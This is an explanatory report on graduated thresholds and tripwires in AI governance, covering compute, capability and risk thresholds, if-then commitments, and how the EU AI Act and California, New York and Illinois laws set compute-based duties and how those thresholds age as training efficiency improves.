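# Graduated thresholds and tripwires in AI deployment and compute policy

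## The parts of a graduated threshold

A graduated threshold is a rule that ties duties to a measured level and tightens them in steps as the level rises. In AI policy the level is usually the amount of computing used to train a model, what the model can do in a test, or the harm it is expected to add. Lawmakers put such rules into statutes, and AI developers put them into their published safety frameworks. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training passes a set amount of computation, and its developer must then evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI needs safeguards and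 security controls at "High", and at "Critical" it halts further development until those controls meet a stricter standard.

A threshold is the level at which a stated duty or restriction begins. It is a tripwire if it is fixed in advance and someone must act when it is crossed. Schemes with several steps often have a lower warning level, where extra testing, reporting or preparation starts, and a higher action level (some writers say "red line"), where the full safeguards must be in place or the activity must stop. The tolerance band is the range between these two levels, in which work continues under extra checks. A tier is one step of the scheme, with its own set of duties. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed while the rule is in force.

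### Compute, tests and safeguards

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the AI Act. They estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost around $7 million, though this excludes staff and assumes a rather optimistic rental price.

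A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous or important task. Some evaluations are easy to run, such as a set of exam questions on chemistry or biology. Others are much closer to the real task. For example, researchers might ask volunteers with no laboratory background to work through a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, then compare those who had the model's help with those who did not. The same model may do far better with other prompts, further training or more tools, so a poor result means little unless the testers tried hard to get a good one, an effort called elicitation.

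Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model of a given capability. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for, or restrict access to customers it has vetted. It can also protect the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Weight security matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the refusal training.

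### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds and gives each a different role.

Compute is the measure furthest from actual harm. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler point out that some abilities seem to appear in jumps while loss improves smoothly, and that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope when they do. But compute is convenient, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing any trade secrets. Koessler and colleagues therefore use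 it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny and perhaps a few precautions, such as better security, but they would not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Capability thresholds are one step removed from harm and are meant to be the main trigger for additional safeguards, up to and including a pause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that they mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. Two years earlier, Koessler and colleagues criticized developers' practice on much the same grounds, adding that ignoring likelihood can make a developer's thresholds too strict.

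Risk thresholds are defined by the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how much a system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. In theory, this is the ideal trigger because it doesn't depend on choosing the right proxy. It also lets a developer apply one standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set the acceptable risk before it has a finished product to defend. But the estimates are unreliable, and a developer that must stay under a limit has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

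One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to harm, finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit, and uses that level as a guide for the capability threshold. The risk estimate should inform this choice but not dictate it. Day-to-day decisions then depend on whether a model reaches the capability threshold.

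How ready are the estimates now? Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to produce some. For each route of attack they calculate

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and subtract the same product for a world without the AI model. With made-up numbers: 1,000 attempts a year, a 1 per cent success rate and $5 million of damage per success give $50 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the total is $150 million, and the model's contribution is $100 million. They also scale AI-enabled harm by how the developer releases the model, with a factor of 1 for open public access through the developer's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. The arithmetic is easy and the inputs are not. For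 cyberattacks they describe their own values as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. The case for keeping risk thresholds in the background has not weakened much since 2024.

The choice of quantity still has practical effects. In Anterola and colleagues' comparison of cyber thresholds, OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

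*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) disagrees with this division of labour. It proposes compute as the main trigger for a pause in AI development, arguing that capability tests cannot cover failures nobody has thought of, and would use tests only to recalibrate the compute level over time. That is a fair point about tests, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a count of training compute leaves out capability that comes from how people use a model after training, including the computing it consumes while it runs. It still keeps training compute as a useful pre-screen. The disagreement seems to depend on which dangers people fear most. They can write a test for a known misuse, but for unknown dangers they have little to go on except the size of the training run.

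### If-then commitments and tripwires

Many actions in developers' frameworks take the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the idea's early development in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, called the tripwire capability, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and must delay deployment or development until they are ready.

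His worked example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its interactive advice would give such a person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear. These restrictions do not apply to models without the capability.

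Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes criteria for which capabilities deserve a tripwire. The threat should have a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in total damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The risk should also be hard to reduce, since an easy fix doesn't need to be committed to in advance. Of his six candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons and two concern cyberattacks; the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He pairs tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run.

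Part of the attraction is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, since the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond the tests. Such commitments suit some risks better than others. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that harms which build up over many small incidents may call for noticing and reacting instead, and that no test will fully rule out a tripwire capability. When Karnofsky wrote, he thought that the best models were not close to the tripwires under discussion. By 2025 several developers had announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

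### The five parts

A simple if-then commitment has one level. A graduated scheme needs five parts: a measured quantity, one or more levels, a tolerance band, a response at each level, and a rule for standing down (lifting a tier's duties after something has triggered them).

A hypothetical developer fears that its models could break into company networks. The measured quantity is the number of practice break-ins, out of 50, that a model completes without help. The warning level is 20 and the action level is 35. Below 20, the developer runs the test once before each release and does nothing more. In the tolerance band, from 20 to 34, its models stay on sale, but it repeats the test every month, sends the scores to a regulator and starts strengthening security for the weights. At 35, it must not release the model until it has finished that security work and begun vetting customers. It may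 stand down and drop the monthly tests once an outside team, making a serious effort at elicitation, has twice scored the model below 20.

Suppose the March model scores 24 and the September model scores 38. The developer has had six months to build the security, so the release is delayed by a few weeks at most. If the March model had scored 12 instead, and the September model still 38, the score would have crossed the whole band from one test to the next, and the developer would have prepared nothing.

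Real schemes vary every one of these parts. The level can move with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. For the response, Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that a crude measure such as compute should trigger light and provisional duties, and that burdensome or final ones should wait for a better measure. Other things being equal, a stricter duty should have a higher threshold. The same reasoning supports lifting duties that prove unnecessary. A finished model does not usually become less capable, so the grounds for lifting a duty tend to be better evidence about the model or better defences elsewhere. Heim and Koessler therefore want developers to be free to drop precautions imposed by a compute threshold once closer study shows they are not needed.

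"Tolerance band" is a descriptive term here, and AI laws and frameworks use other words. Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds" in its early warning evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to "buffers" between evaluations and thresholds. Karnofsky also writes of a "buffer", by which he means acting when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is clearly present. Many frameworks simply list risk tiers. Risk tolerance is a different concept, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take on. The closest equivalent outside AI is probably the middle region in British safety regulation. For a member of the public near a UK nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators must typically reduce the risk until further measures would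 cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues report that critics find this principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

Setting a threshold involves a tradeoff between false alarms, where the trigger fires without any danger, and missed alarms, where the danger is present but the trigger does not fire. An early trigger can catch a sudden jump in capability while there is still time to prepare, but it also catches many harmless models, whose developers then have to deal with tests, paperwork and delay. Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but leads to more missed ones. The best choice depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does, and regulators generally have to choose before good evidence exists, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*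 calls the "evidence dilemma". If the trigger is vague, people who cannot tell what the rule allows may abandon harmless work, or carry on with risky work and claim to have complied. A number anyone can check removes much of that doubt, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that such numbers put the focus on what is measurable even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk.

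## Compute thresholds in law and the duties they trigger

Lawmakers who want to regulate the riskiest AI models first have to identify them, preferably before anyone can misuse them. Rules tied directly to dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. By then the model may have caused serious harm, or someone may have stolen it.

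Developers know their training compute much earlier. A common rule of thumb for a typical language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and by six. A model with 330 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As Heim and Koessler point out, companies make this estimate for their own reasons, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips.

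Compute is also hard to game. To stay below a compute limit, a developer has to train less, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. With a limit on benchmark scores, it may be able to lower its score without making its product much worse.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, argues that a compute threshold can single out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. This is persuasive at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the computing for a run costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The argument is weaker at 10²⁵ FLOP, because plenty of venture-backed companies could afford the $7 million cost.

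Compute is not a good measure of danger, so Heim and Koessler want it used only as a first filter. They compare it with the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess their systemic risks, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a hiring tool can discriminate and a model can infringe copyright whatever the size of the training run.

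### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, two weeks before the rules for such models began to apply. The guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as an indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, images or video. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the category if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Providers of general-purpose models, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

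Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, the two weeks may well start before training has finished. The heavier duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

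When it submits its notice, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics exceptionally keep it from posing a systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the higher tier.

Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have the same duties as one trained with four times as much. Six months after a designation, the provider may ask the Commission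 to reconsider it on new grounds and lift it.

Breaches can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could begin imposing these fines in August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

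A company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its obligations then cover only the modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025), and the rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model. If the company cannot reasonably know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

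The one-third threshold is high compared with the compute that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually takes. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the original compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Yet improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The rule also has an odd result for very large models. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay under the one-third threshold, even though a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

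### Federal and state rules in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a federal threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to report current and planned training to the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order set a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, and the binding compute thresholds in the United States now come from state law.

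California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a new covered model. He later signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

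Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

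Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models. The framework must describe the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". California therefore sets the compute threshold itself but lets each company choose its capability thresholds, which should matter more.

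The revenue test exempts companies from duties they could not easily afford, but revenue is no better than compute as a guide to danger. A start-up with billions in investment and hardly any sales stays in the lower tier, whatever its model can do. The lower tier's duties are also weaker than they appear, because SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, as do the main penalties in New York and Illinois. Even for a large developer, $1 million is less than 2 per cent of the computing bill for a 10²⁶ run.

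The original threshold in New York's RAISE Act combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost test would have excluded few models at first. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and a rewrite in March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite adopts California's definitions, including the revenue tier. The Assembly's version of the rewrite, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds a condition closer to a licence, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement about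 its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for a missing statement. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research.

Illinois goes furthest, adding an annual audit to thresholds and fines that match New York's. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days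 of receiving it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The same law firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the leading developers will operate in all of them. Federal action could still undo it. In January 2026, after a White House order aimed at curbing state AI laws, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

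The table gives the position as of October 2026.

| Rule | Level | Main duties | Timing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | About 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force since August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force since August 2025; notice within two weeks | Same as above |
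| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Reports on training, security and red-teaming | Revoked January 2025 | None now |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026; transparency report by release day | None under the civil-penalty clause |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Also a safety framework and risk summaries | Framework review every year; internal-use summary every three months by default | $1 million per violation |
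| New York RAISE Act | California's two tiers | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also need a framework, risk summaries and a disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027; statement renewed every two years | Large developers: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's two tiers | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and, for large developers, an annual audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Large developers: $1 million, then $3 million |

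### Two models under the same rules

Suppose a company trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it in the EU and all three states in March 2027. In the EU, the model's training compute is twice the threshold for systemic risk. The company has to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties unless it can persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. In the United States, the company has no duties for this model under the three state laws, even if it earns $50 billion a year, because revenue matters only once a model has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The revoked executive order would not have covered the model either.

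If the company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its duties in the EU stay the same because the Act has no higher threshold than 10²⁵, though it would presumably be harder to argue that a model at twenty times the threshold is an exception. Under the executive order, the company would have had to report its plans to the federal government. In the states, its duties depend on its revenue in 2026.

A frontier developer with revenue of $200 million publishes the short transparency report and must report any critical safety incident. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

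With revenue of $2 billion in 2026, the company is already a large developer when it releases the model. It needs a safety framework in California and New York, and disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois. In the Illinois law's first year, a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under its framework, although the state does not require a framework until 2028. The company will probably use its California framework.

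No duty triggered by compute alone, at either threshold, requires a company to stop training or withhold a model. The closest is the disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, which a company can satisfy by filing paperwork and paying a fee.

### What a developer can know in advance

Under the American state laws, a company that passes 10²⁶ operations takes on the duties automatically and cannot avoid them by arguing that its model is harmless. The remaining doubts are mostly about how to count operations. All three states include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning, perhaps without having planned to.

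Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because they think later training adds little to the total and measuring it again for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Their figures date from 2024, before developers scaled up reinforcement learning in earnest, and the legislators' broader count now looks like the better choice, although it makes the total harder to predict. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention, so the same model can have different totals under EU and state law.

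The states also have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it lightly may well end up with a "frontier model", because the count includes the original training run. In California and New York, the company is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing that the company itself "has used, or intends to use". Illinois's definition omits those words, so the company's status there is less clear.

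Under the EU's presumption, a provider knows that it must notify the Commission but not whether its arguments against the presumption will succeed, so a prudent company will prepare for the full duties in the meantime. Allowing rebuttal is still sensible when the measure is crude and the duties are expensive, because a harmless model can be exempted. The states don't allow rebuttal, which is easier to defend when the duty is a one-page transparency report than when it is an annual audit.

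Official discretion is the hardest to plan around. A provider well below 10²⁵ FLOP can't rule out designation, and Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission has broad leeway in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced models". The one-third rule for modified models is also only indicative. The test is whether the change to the model is significant, which the Commission decides case by case. New York's regulator has a narrower power to add reporting and publication requirements for developers already covered by the RAISE Act.

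That uncertainty provides some protection, because the Commission can act on a dangerous model that took little compute to train. California, New York and Illinois would need new legislation to bring such a model under these duties. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

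## How compute thresholds age and how they are updated

A compute threshold is a fixed number, but the models above and below it change every year. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so a model that would have worried legislators when they set the threshold can later fall below it. Companies also spend more on compute each year, which pushes other models above it.

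Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, reaching it in two years would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, it would take 10²⁵ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table adds other rates and the cost of the compute at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Computing cost after two years |
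|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $780,000 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | $70,000 |
| 50× | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | $2,800 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that first required 10²⁵ FLOP will require 10²³ FLOP two years later. The EU's guidelines begin to treat models as general-purpose at that level.

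Growing compute budgets have the opposite effect, because they take more companies over a fixed threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A company that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP today and increases its compute at that rate will use 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It will then be well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, even though it is no closer to the leading developers.

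Whether that makes the threshold too broad depends on its purpose. If the law targets a fixed level of capability, the company's new model probably belongs above the threshold, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP will produce a more capable model in two years than it does now. If the law is meant to find the few models whose abilities nobody has studied yet, the threshold catches too many. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, prefer the second purpose and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the present one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small new models that pose a known danger, while giving the regulator large harmless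 ones to review.

A regulator with the first aim also should not lower the threshold as fast as training efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit, because society may get better at handling a given capability, or attackers may lose interest in it. They distinguish more efficient training from cheaper chips, which let more companies afford 10²⁵ FLOP but do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do. The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think this instruction may reflect a misunderstanding.

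### How many models will cross

Erben and colleagues forecast the total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. They warn that hundreds of models could strain the authorities' capacity to assess them, but the range is too wide to help much in deciding how many assessors to hire.

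At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months. If smaller developers expand as fast as the leaders, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will follow the number above 10²⁵ with a lag of roughly that length. Raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would therefore delay growth in the number of covered models by about a year and a half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have already passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

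Growth in training compute may be slowing, however. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Slower growth would mean fewer models crossing the threshold, but that isn't reassuring. Erben and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that uses little compute, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

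### How fast efficiency improves

A widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year (interval 1.8 to 6.4 times). Updated data widens the interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year, according to Epoch AI's survey of the estimates.

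Several later estimates are higher. According to the survey, the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, is about 6 times a year. The same researchers also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They found gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but call this method "quite unreliable".

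*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest headline figure. For each level of capability, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, then averaged the slopes using subjective weights. The result implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months, but it depends heavily on the weights. Epoch AI lists the median from this work as 16 times a year and the author's overall guess as 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

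*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model capable of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. This supports the lower estimates only indirectly, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

The Epoch AI survey puts the gain at around 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and says the answer might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". The data are poor because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, and there is hardly any public information about the compute used in later training. Most estimates also treat every developer as equally efficient at any given time. One critic calculated that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate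 could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published figures.

A single yearly rate may not describe algorithmic progress at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of language-model training, compared older and newer designs at different scales. According to figures quoted by Epoch AI, the modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains depend on scale in this way, dangerous capabilities may reach very small training runs more slowly than the table above suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

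The wide range makes it hard for a regulator to decide how far to lower a threshold. After two years, a threshold lowered by a factor of 2 each year would be 625 times higher than one lowered by a factor of 50 each year. A threshold set too low would cover a great many ordinary projects. Even a correct threshold would eventually be hard to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as the compute requirement falls, developers can train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

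### What training compute leaves out

A training total also excludes inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it replies, or make several attempts and choose among them, and it often does better on hard problems when it uses more compute. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can use much more compute per answer. The first model's training compute would be ten times the AI Act's threshold and the second's a tenth of it, though both models have the same capability. Neither the Act's threshold nor the one in the revoked American order took inference into account.

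Adding inference compute to the total would be complicated. The amount varies between requests, depends on what the user will pay for, and is unknown before release. It is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, made a broader case against compute thresholds in July 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument that a model's capability also depends on its data, its design and the work done after the main training run, while its risk depends on how people use it. The paper contrasts compute thresholds with those for birth weight in medicine and obstacles near airports, where the measured quantity has a direct and well-studied connection to harm. Its examples include Llama-3 8B,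 which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B.

The examples compare models by size, but a small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. The smaller models were also newer. The examples are therefore good evidence that a fixed threshold ages, but weaker evidence about whether compute separates strong models from weak ones in the same year.

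Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the threshold's limited role as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. They also expected improvements after the main training run to be too small to move a model ahead by several generations.

Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which can go on to pass the tests, but less well for dangerous models below it, which may never be tested. More efficient training and heavier use of inference compute both increase the number of dangerous models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if someone notices them.

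### Moving the line

A typical training run lasts two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer can plan most easily if it knows before starting that the threshold will not change until the run is finished. The drawback for the regulator is that developers who know the threshold in advance can arrange their training to stay below it.

Scheduled reviews come close to giving developers that assurance. Erben and colleagues propose two a year, at which the regulator would consider the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and new evidence on efficiency. If reviews fell in January and July, a four-month run that began in February would finish under the rule it started with, but a six-month run that began in April would not. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds. To keep covering only frontier models,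 each threshold would also have to allow for training runs to roughly double in size before the next review. Developers may time their projects around the reviews, however, and the regulator may not be able to respond to a February breakthrough until July.

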